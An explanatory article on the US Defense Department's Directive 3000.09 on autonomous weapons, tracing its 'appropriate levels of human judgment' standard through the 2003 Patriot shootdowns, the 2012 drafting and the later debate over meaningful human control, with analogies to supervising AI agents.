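# "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive on autonomous weapons, and what it implies for supervising AI agents

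## What the directive covers and where a human decision can sit

DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the US military's policy on weapons that can carry out part or all of an attack without a person steering them. The Department of Defense issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version on 25 January 2023. Its central rule is that designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule covers both homing missiles and drones that find their own targets, and it does not require a person to approve each shot.

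The directive has drawn interest outside the military because it sets out in detail how people can stay in charge of machines that act faster, or in greater numbers, than anyone can check. A firm that runs many AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) has a similar problem, usually with less at stake. The directive places most of the human decisions before the machine acts.

### An internal rule, not a law

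A directive is an internal order of the Department of War. Under the department's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), which governs such documents, directives set policy, delegate authority and assign responsibilities. They bind the secretary's office, the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defense agencies, but not the public or the rest of the government. Direction to outsiders has to go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Directive 3000.09 therefore affects a weapons manufacturer only indirectly, because its customer has to comply.

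Congress did not pass the directive, so the department can rewrite it without a vote. However, the secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The White House can also order a rewrite, and did so on 5 June 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes a presidential memorandum that gave the department 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that.

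A September 2025 executive order, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (Federal Register, 2025), lets the Department of Defense use "Department of War" as a secondary title. "Department of Defense" remains its name in statute, and "DoD" and "DoW" in official papers refer to the same department.

The directive sets out when a weapon needs extra scrutiny on top of the ordinary process for buying arms. It does not prohibit or allow any specific type of weapon, as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, although people have often taken it for a ban or a licence.

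### One battery, three modes

The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by what the operator does. A hypothetical air-defence battery has a radar, a computer and a rack of missiles, and its crew can run it in three ways.

In the first mode, the radar detects aircraft, the computer identifies them and ranks them by threat, and the operator selects one to attack. The computer may then time the shot, and the missile homes in by itself. In this mode the battery is a semi-autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target or group of targets. Much of the process can be automated in a semi-autonomous system, so long as the operator chooses the target.

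The glossary excludes general classes and types of target from the term "specific target group." The operator may therefore select a particular flight of enemy bombers and let the battery engage them, but an instruction to shoot down any bomber of a certain model would not qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical borderline case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition does not make clear whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

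In the second mode the computer selects incoming aircraft and fires without waiting for anyone, while an operator watches the screen. In the third mode the same software runs with nobody in a position to step in, perhaps because the crew has taken shelter. In both modes the battery is an autonomous weapon system, which the glossary defines as a weapon that can select targets and engage them after activation with no further action from an operator. In the second mode it also belongs to a subset called operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, whose operators can intervene and stop engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revised text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system.

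None of these definitions depends on artificial intelligence. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Gregory Allen gives the example of the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone whose autonomous mode needs only traditional software. In that mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for radio emissions that match its library of enemy radars, then flies at the source and attacks it.

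The directive also defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but a semi-autonomous one by what people intend it to do. So the same hardware may change category when its owners change the rules for using it. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril, which can recognise and track targets by itself and could plausibly count as autonomous. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on whether to attack. For approval purposes, the department classifies a weapon by its most autonomous mode. The imaginary battery, which has all three modes, therefore counts as an autonomous weapon even if its crew nearly always uses the first.

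### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Most public debate uses different terms from the directive, based on a "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A human *in* the loop has to act before the weapon can attack, and a human *on* the loop watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon completes the cycle without human action. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons, in that order. The match is rough, since an operator "in the loop" may have chosen the target and left the moment of firing to the computer.

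Neither phrase is the directive's standard, and neither appears in its text, but senior officers have misdescribed what it requires. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for counter-drone weapons, said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made a similar claim two months later. In the CSIS article, Allen wrote of Pelini, "He is simply wrong." The directive's text has changed since then, but the point still holds. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the directive calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. This is less strict than the rival standard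 of meaningful human control, which critics of such weapons proposed in 2013 and which concerns individual attacks.

Another weakness of the loop phrases is that they describe a single moment. For example, two batteries might both be in supervised mode. Testers have spent years trying to fool the first, and its commander has switched it on for one night over an empty stretch of sea. The second is untested and runs around the clock beside a civilian airport. Both have a human on the loop, but their testing, location and hours of operation are more informative.

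### Eight points of decision

The directive's requirements spread human decisions across a weapon's whole life. For the imaginary battery they would fall roughly as follows.

| Point | Who decides | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers and programme managers | Which modes the battery has, what the operator sees, how the crew turns functions on and off |
| Testing | Test officials | Whether it works as expected against an enemy who jams, deceives and adapts |
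| Legal review | Military lawyers | Whether acquiring or modifying it is consistent with domestic and international law |
| Approval | Senior officials | Whether to develop it, and later whether to field it |
| Mission planning | The commander and staff | Where it stands, which airspace it covers, for how long, in which mode |
| Activation | The commander or operator | Whether to switch it on in the conditions of the day |
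| Each engagement | The operator, in the first mode only | Which aircraft or group to attack |
| Stopping | The operator | Whether to break off an engagement or shut the battery down |

(Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. For many autonomous weapons the approval row involves a special review by three senior officials, once before formal development and once before fielding.)

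Several of the early decisions are supposed to still hold during a battle, long after the people who made them have left. The main way to ensure this is to set operating limits on the time, area, target types and conditions in which the weapon is approved to act. The directive requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must break off the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. After the weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or operating environment that require new tests.

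The stated aim of these requirements is to make unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. The directive does not aim for zero risk, since a weapon that never fired would meet that standard but be useless. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives.

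The first six rows of the table make up *system-level control*, in which people decide what a system may do, where, when and after what tests, instead of deciding on each action. *Per-action approval* makes the seventh row compulsory, so a person must approve each engagement before it happens. For a software agent, this would mean that a person must approve each consequential step, such as making a payment or deleting a file. The directive requires system-level control of every weapon it covers, but has no general rule of per-action approval. The definition of semi-autonomous weapons comes close to such a rule, but even there a person's single choice of target, such as a flight of four bombers, can cover four shots.

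The power to stop an engagement fits neither label well. An operator who has it can veto individual actions, which resembles per-action approval. But under supervision the missile flies if the operator is distracted, whereas under per-action approval nothing happens until the operator agrees. How useful the veto is depends on how many seconds the operator has and how much the screen shows.

### Three duties under the law of war

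Whatever the mode, the people who plan, order and carry out attacks have legal duties, and three matter most here. *Distinction* requires them to attack only combatants and other military targets, never civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions in attack* means taking feasible steps to spare civilians, including verifying the target, choosing the weapon and timing with care, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm looks excessive.

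The directive covers these duties together, by requiring anyone who authorises, directs or operates a covered weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. It is harder to say at which point in the table a person can fulfil them. Distinction is sometimes possible well in advance. If no civilian aircraft flies as fast as an incoming missile, for example, a speed threshold does much to tell them apart. Proportionality is harder to judge in advance, because it depends on who is underneath when the wreckage comes down, and that changes by the hour. A commander who judges it in the morning is relying on that judgment still being right in the afternoon. Short activation times and small areas make that reliance reasonable, so the operating limits have legal as well as technical weight.

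### What the directive leaves out

The directive applies to lethal and non-lethal force, and to kinetic and non-kinetic force, which means that a weapon does not have to hit anything physically to come under it. But its scope has gaps. It does not apply to:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, however autonomous
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance by laser or wire
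- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Some of these exclusions are easy to understand. An unguided bomb doesn't select targets, and a person steers a wire-guided missile all the way. The exclusion of mines is stranger, since a device that stays in place and explodes under whatever sets it off arguably fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. Exclusion removes only the directive's own requirements, so the law of war still applies to mines.

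Of the directive's exclusions, the one for systems that are not weapons has become contentious. Militaries now use software that combines sensor feeds, proposes targets and matches them to the closest drone or gun. The directive defines "weapon system" using the department's general dictionary of military terms, and it is debatable how much of this software the term covers. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in the CSIS paper on defining autonomy, contend that the choice of whom to strike is moving from the munition to the software that commands it. They want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets, whether or not it has a physical body. Just Security asks only that the update clarify where AI agents that draw up courses of action for a commander would belong.

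The directive clearly does not cover cyberspace. It therefore does not apply to a program that breaks into an enemy's network and chooses its own targets there, though such a program would be the military system most similar to a civilian AI agent. The directive's rules were developed around missiles and drones, so applying them to software agents is arguing by analogy.

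## 2003 to 2012: the Patriot shootdowns and the first directive

Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, is much like the hypothetical battery and has been in service with the US Army since 1984. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, and none did any damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense. Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three men aboard. Trained crews were on duty both times. The inquiries into why the crews did not prevent the shootdowns describe the kind of failure that the first directive tried to prevent nine years later.

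### The automatic mode

Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator to authorise each shot, while its automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would have mattered little. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and it is easier to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

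Hawley's early studies found the software too "brittle" for this, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. In its first guidance, the army told units not to use automatic mode.

The 1991 Gulf War changed the army's mind about the Patriot's automatic mode. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but nothing worse happened, and the army came home trusting the mode more than Hawley thought was justified. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the risks of having people supervise such a system. The army went ahead with automatic operation anyway, and reduced the training and experience of its crews.

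### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent the coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, the crew fired, and the missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

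The crew had followed its rules for self-defence. US Central Command's own investigation reached the same conclusion, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry traced much of the mistake to earlier decisions by people outside the crew. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, when they could have been limited to the known threat from Iraq, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted them. Instructors had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio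 relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of what else was in the air. The crew also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

Some causes had nothing to do with Patriot's design. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The planners who set the route home had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

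The ministry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it means that the battery was isolated from its headquarters, not that it fired automatically. The ministry's summary describes a crew that chose to launch and does not name the battery's mode.

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before anything fired. Some units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the computer could pick a target but not fire at it. On 2 April, Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his carrier, despite this precaution, which may have contributed to his death.

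In Hawley's account, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post meant only to prepare when he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile, it turned on its seeker and detected White's F/A-18.

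Central Command gave a different version, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later the crew of a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for them. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

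The two versions disagree about whether the track was a phantom or the aircraft itself, and about whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), is closer to Central Command's version on the first point, since it describes the jet as misclassified. In both versions, several people could have prevented the shot.

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller for each shot. A ballistic missile often arrives before a controller can give permission, and Hawley thought the decision had in effect taken Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have caused.

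### Where the inquiries put the blame

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the army had trained crews to trust the software.

That protocol would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, compared with nine missile engagements. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At an error rate of one in a million, they would have misidentified friendly aircraft as enemies a handful of times. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

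Hawley's team began its own study in 2004, after Major General Michael Vane, the chief of air defence artillery, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the team found designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to watch, a practice the team called "undisciplined automation". The crews then showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The team avoided putting too much blame on the crews, because they had done what their training and commanders encouraged. It traced these problems to choices that engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

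*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, also considers causes other than the crews' actions. It uses the shootdowns and the US Navy's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as evidence that flaws in procurement and software development contribute to such accidents.

The operators' actions still mattered. The crew would probably not have shot down the Tornado if it had taken longer to fire. In the F/A-18 case, an army board decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. But a rule requiring a person to approve each shot would not have saved the Tornado, since by the British account the crew did approve that shot.

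Patriot was already supposed to be under "positive human control". In Hawley's experience, nobody had clearly defined this requirement, and developers and users thought they had met it even when there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. The army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator's explicit consent to each engagement. Hawley's team found that design changes of this kind required more training. Hawley did not want to abolish the automatic mode. He wrote that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who controlled the system too tightly.

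### Writing the directive

In the summer of 2012, the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to a report on the new directive by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, led the group that drafted the directive. Its definition of failure is broad enough to cover both shootdowns, though the directive does not mention Patriot. The definition includes human error, breakdowns in how people and machines interact, software errors, poor communications and unanticipated situations. Scharre later wrote the preface to Hawley's paper, in which he called the army's experience with Patriot vital for understanding what role people should have in automated weapons.

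The drafters had to define an autonomous weapon. *What degree of human involvement should there be* (Sauer and Scharre, 2021) discusses why definitions based on a machine's intelligence tend to fail. Scharre had noticed that people call a machine autonomous while it seems mysterious, and merely automated once they can see how it works. He preferred to ask whether the weapon searches for and selects targets on its own. Saxon (2016) reports in *A human touch* that the drafters based their definition on selecting and engaging targets because they wanted to focus on lethality, where human judgment and the law of war both apply.

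It is harder to establish why they wrote "judgment" and not "control". They cannot have been answering the campaign for "meaningful human control", which adopted that phrase only in 2013. One clue is that the 2012 text uses "human control" in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons, where people must keep control "over the decision to select individual targets and specific target groups". The general rule also had to cover autonomous weapons, and with those nobody makes that decision for each target. Requiring control in this sense would have ruled out the weapons that the directive was setting up a procedure to approve. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding whether to use the weapon at all.

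Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, gives a similar reason in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He explains that the US government opposes "meaningful human control" because the phrase implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet. He adds that the directive leaves out "human in the loop" on purpose. His account is good evidence of what officials came to think, but weaker evidence of what the drafters had in mind in 2012.

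The directive probably left the word "appropriate" open because a single sentence had to cover homing missiles, ships' guns and radar jammers. Decisions to use force also involve many people. In Scharre's example of a cruise missile launched from a ship, specialists plan the targets, others approve them, a commander authorises the launch, and somebody else may press the button. One fixed level of judgment would hardly suit all these people and weapons. It would also have dated quickly, and the directive required the under secretary for policy to keep the guidance under review as technology changed.

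The drawback was that it is easy to claim to have met an undefined standard, as Hawley had seen with "positive human control". Saxon called the policy "somewhat vague" and predicted that the growing speed of autonomous weapons would eventually make its standard ineffective. Much therefore depended on the more specific rules that accompanied the phrase.

### What the 2012 text required

Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive on 21 November 2012. Several of the rules that the Department of Defense adopted that day bear directly on what had gone wrong in Iraq:

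- Controls had to be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case, the tactical director either did not know or did not remember what "ready" would do.
- Testing had to look for unexpected behaviour in complex surroundings. After any later change to the system, testers had to check that its critical safety features still worked.
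- The military services had to certify that operators had the training to exercise appropriate levels of judgment, and to review that training periodically.
- Commanders had to use each weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing and doctrine. Improvised fixes, such as leaving a battery in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, would at least have raised a question under this rule.

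The 2012 directive already set a time limit on engagements. Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the directive did not limit their area until the 2023 revision.

Three groups of weapons could go through the ordinary approval process. The first was semi-autonomous weapons, provided that those on unmanned platforms would not select new targets if they lost contact with their operators. The second was supervised autonomous weapons that defended manned bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too sudden or numerous for people to handle, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The third was autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

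Anything else had to pass the two-stage review by three senior officials. In 2012 these were the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For an urgent military need, they could ask the deputy secretary to waive the review's requirements, except the legal review.

The words about humans as targets only limited an exemption from senior review. A supervised defensive gun that selected people as targets, or an autonomous weapon for attacking infantry, would have had to go to the three officials, who could have approved it. A semi-autonomous weapon could attack people without that review, as long as an operator had selected them. The 2023 text uses "materiel targets" instead, which Scharre considers the same in substance.

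The second exemption appears to have covered a Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode while its crew watched, so a weapon of the type that had shot down two friendly aircraft could have avoided senior review. The rules on testing, controls and training would still have applied. Horowitz defends the exemption on the grounds that such systems have existed for decades and that the ordinary reviews are enough to ensure they are safe. But Patriot had been in service for 19 years when it hit the Tornado, so long service alone is weak evidence of safety.

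### A ban or a green light

The directive came out two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described the directive as the first policy announcement by any country on such weapons. Early readers disagreed on whether the directive restricted these weapons or permitted them.

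Many thought the directive restricted autonomous weapons. *New US policy*, published by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, said that a human must always be "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force, and that for up to ten years the Defense Department could generally develop or use only non-lethal fully autonomous systems. It also cited Human Rights Watch's view that the policy amounted to the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. Some press coverage went further and said that an accountable person would decide on every lethal shot by a flying robot. Duck of Minerva's *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, a blog post from November 2012, quoted this claim and questioned whether the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was so clear-cut.

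Mark Gubrud read the directive the opposite way in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). He belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, and at first glance he saw the directive as a "stony rejection" of that demand. He thought it presumed that the United States would develop, deploy and use autonomous weapons under certain guidelines.

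Gubrud's reading was closer to the text. The directive contained no prohibition, so the campaign was wrong to treat senior approval as a waiver from one. The directive also explained how to get approvals, whereas a moratorium would have suspended them. The idea of a moratorium still had some basis, because most lethal autonomous weapons could not proceed without three signatures, and the directive was due to expire in November 2022 unless the department renewed it.

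The confusion may have mattered little at first. Officials thought the technology could be years away, according to *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013). But Horowitz says many people inside the Pentagon also thought the directive banned autonomous weapons, and that this belief was still slowing adoption of the weapons in 2025.

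## 2013 to 2018: the demand for meaningful human control and the American reply

In April 2013, five months after the Pentagon issued its directive, a small British organisation called Article 36 called for international law to require "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. The organisation, which helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, is named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Its phrase became the main rival to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the United States answered it at length in August 2018.

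Despite their different slogans, both sides thought it worthless to have a person approve shots without understanding them. They disagreed mainly about how much a single human decision may cover.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36's *Killer Robots* was about British policy. A defence minister, Lord Astor, had just told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based only on its sensors as a small technical step. Under the doctrine, this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets a few parameters of a weapon's mission, so promising "human control" without defining it rules out very little.

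Its own proposal had three requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the objectives, the weapon's effects and why an object has come up as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

Later that year, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gave diplomats an example that both sides have used since. A person presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, and has no other information. This person is in the loop and approves every shot, but does not exercise meaningful control.

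In the same paper, Article 36 discussed the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches a patch of ground for a heat signature like that of a combat vehicle's engine and attacks the first object that matches. The commander chooses the patch but not the vehicle, and a tractor or a school bus might match too. Article 36 did not say whether the shell was acceptable, but reasoned that if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander should know what else is there and be able to apply the law. Limits on area and time are operating limits, the directive's main tool. So the critics' standard included some system-level control from the start, and added a requirement that a person consider each attack.

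### What counts as one attack

The fullest list of what the standard involves came from Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, set out four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
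- timely human action, and a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

Much of this has to happen before a war, in design and training. Roff and Moyes also allowed intervention to come from another system or process as well as from a human, and "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days.

Roff and Moyes were much stricter about who decides. Armed forces distinguish the tactical level, where units fight, from the operational and strategic levels, where commanders plan campaigns. In Roff and Moyes's view, approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks within it. They held that someone at the tactical level has to judge each attack, and that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

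They based this on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified. Its rules on precautions address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which must mean people. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36 (2016) added that a target must offer a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A person therefore has to assess the target at that time, and cannot meet this duty by programming the assessment into a machine beforehand.

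However, one attack in the legal sense can involve several strikes on several objects. Suppose the crew of the imaginary air-defence battery sees eight missiles approaching together, and the commander switches to the second mode for ten minutes. That decision covers eight engagements, and it seems natural to call them a single attack. But if the battery stays in that mode for a month, the commander's decision in the first week can hardly count as a judgment about an aircraft that appears in the fourth. The decision stops being about a single attack somewhere between these two cases, and neither paper gives a limit in hours or kilometres.

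Article 36 worried that autonomous weapons would stretch the meaning of "attack". If the word came to cover a whole operation, a commander could judge the operation lawful on its broad expected results even though it contained unlawful strikes. Article 36 also cited this as a reason not to rely on national weapon reviews, because the weapons under review would be loosening the legal tests that reviewers applied. Instead of a limit, it offered a rule of thumb that a larger area or a longer time means less control when the surroundings are equally complex. A large stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

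### Stricter and looser versions

Many people shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, noted in 2014 that the shorter phrase might now refer to control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. States held their first Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons that May. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

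The strictest version came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which told the same meeting that a commander needs "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) called for people to control the selection and engagement of targets. In Geneva in April 2018, the researcher Anja Dahlmann described "boxed autonomy" as the scenario with the least human control. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) reports that in this scenario people gather the information and set all the safeguards in advance, and nobody has an immediate understanding of the situation.

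The table applies these versions to the battery. The last column is an inference, since none of the sources discusses that example.

| Version | Least that a person must do | Could the battery fire by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | See the whole target area, have time to deliberate about the target, be able to suspend the attack quickly | No, because missiles arrive too fast |
| Human Rights Watch | Select targets and decide when to fire | Perhaps against missiles, but not against aircraft |
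| Article 36 | Make an informed decision on each attack, which may include several targets | Yes for one salvo, no for a month on watch |
| Boxed autonomy | Set limits and safeguards beforehand | Yes, even with nobody watching |

The "perhaps" reflects a distinction in Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) between autonomous weapons and "automatic" ones, which follow a programmed sequence in a more structured setting. The paper suggested that automatic systems could handle missile defence.

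### Why Human Rights Watch rejected control in advance

*Making the Case* also replied to people who thought control at the design and deployment stages was enough. Human Rights Watch argued that deciding to deploy an autonomous weapon is different from deciding to attack. A commander who judges proportionality at deployment has to rely on the programmer's and manufacturer's predictions, which may fail because parts of a large program interact in untested ways or because the weapon adapts to new surroundings.

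Supporters of autonomous weapons had proposed confining them to places such as deserts or the deep sea. Human Rights Watch answered that armed forces rarely keep to such limits once they own a weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions had also talked about isolated targets in the desert, but armies used those weapons in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch also had little faith in legal reviews, because fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process and there was no public example of a state rejecting a weapon because of one.

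The argument about prediction is strong against a weapon that learns or roams for days, but weaker against a predictable weapon that runs for ten minutes over empty water, where little can change between the decision and the shot. The point about cluster munitions partly addresses this weakness, because it concerns whether anyone will keep to the ten-minute limit.

Human Rights Watch cites a 1907 Hague convention as an early demand for human control, but this precedent can also support the other side. The convention prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. This let a mine drift with nobody in control for up to an hour, so the convention also shows states accepting a time limit as a substitute for human control. The 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines is a better precedent, because it bans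 mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates on command.

Some lawyers saw no need for a new rule. *Out of the loop*, a law article, argues that supporters of a ban underestimate how far the existing law of war will control autonomous weapons.

### The 2015 primer

Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the directive, and Michael Horowitz tried to give the rival phrase a workable meaning. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they tested the proposed definitions against weapons already in use.

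ICRAC's version of meaningful human control would have excluded many existing weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have seconds to decide. Commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a stone once it is in the air. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that fire by themselves under human supervision. Horowitz and Scharre thought a definition excluding all these weapons would never win wide support and would also miss what was new about autonomy.

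They proposed three essential components of meaningful human control. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. The second is that operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The third is that designers, testers and trainers have done the work that makes effective control possible. For the third, they drew on the directive's own rules about testing, controls and training, which brought meaningful human control much closer to the directive's standard. They left open whether the decisive choice should be made in the rules of engagement, the order for a particular attack or the design of the weapon.

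The primer's weakness is that it uses current practice as its benchmark. If a definition must count every accepted weapon as adequately controlled, it can't be used to show that one of them is badly controlled. Roff and Moyes left open how far current practice should shape future norms. Horowitz and Scharre count supervised defensive systems as examples of effective control, arguing that trained operators understand how these weapons work and where they fail. Yet they also cite the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as a real case in which a weapon struck the wrong target and possibly nobody was responsible. Patriot would have met their standard on paper, but the training behind it was poor.

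### Tracking and tracing

By 2018 the phrase "meaningful human control" had plenty of support but still no agreed meaning. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, an article on how the concept works in military operations, says that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a philosophical account with two necessary conditions for such control.

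Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under the influence of a powerful drug may cause harm without controlling it in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and ask whether people and machine together still meet both requirements.

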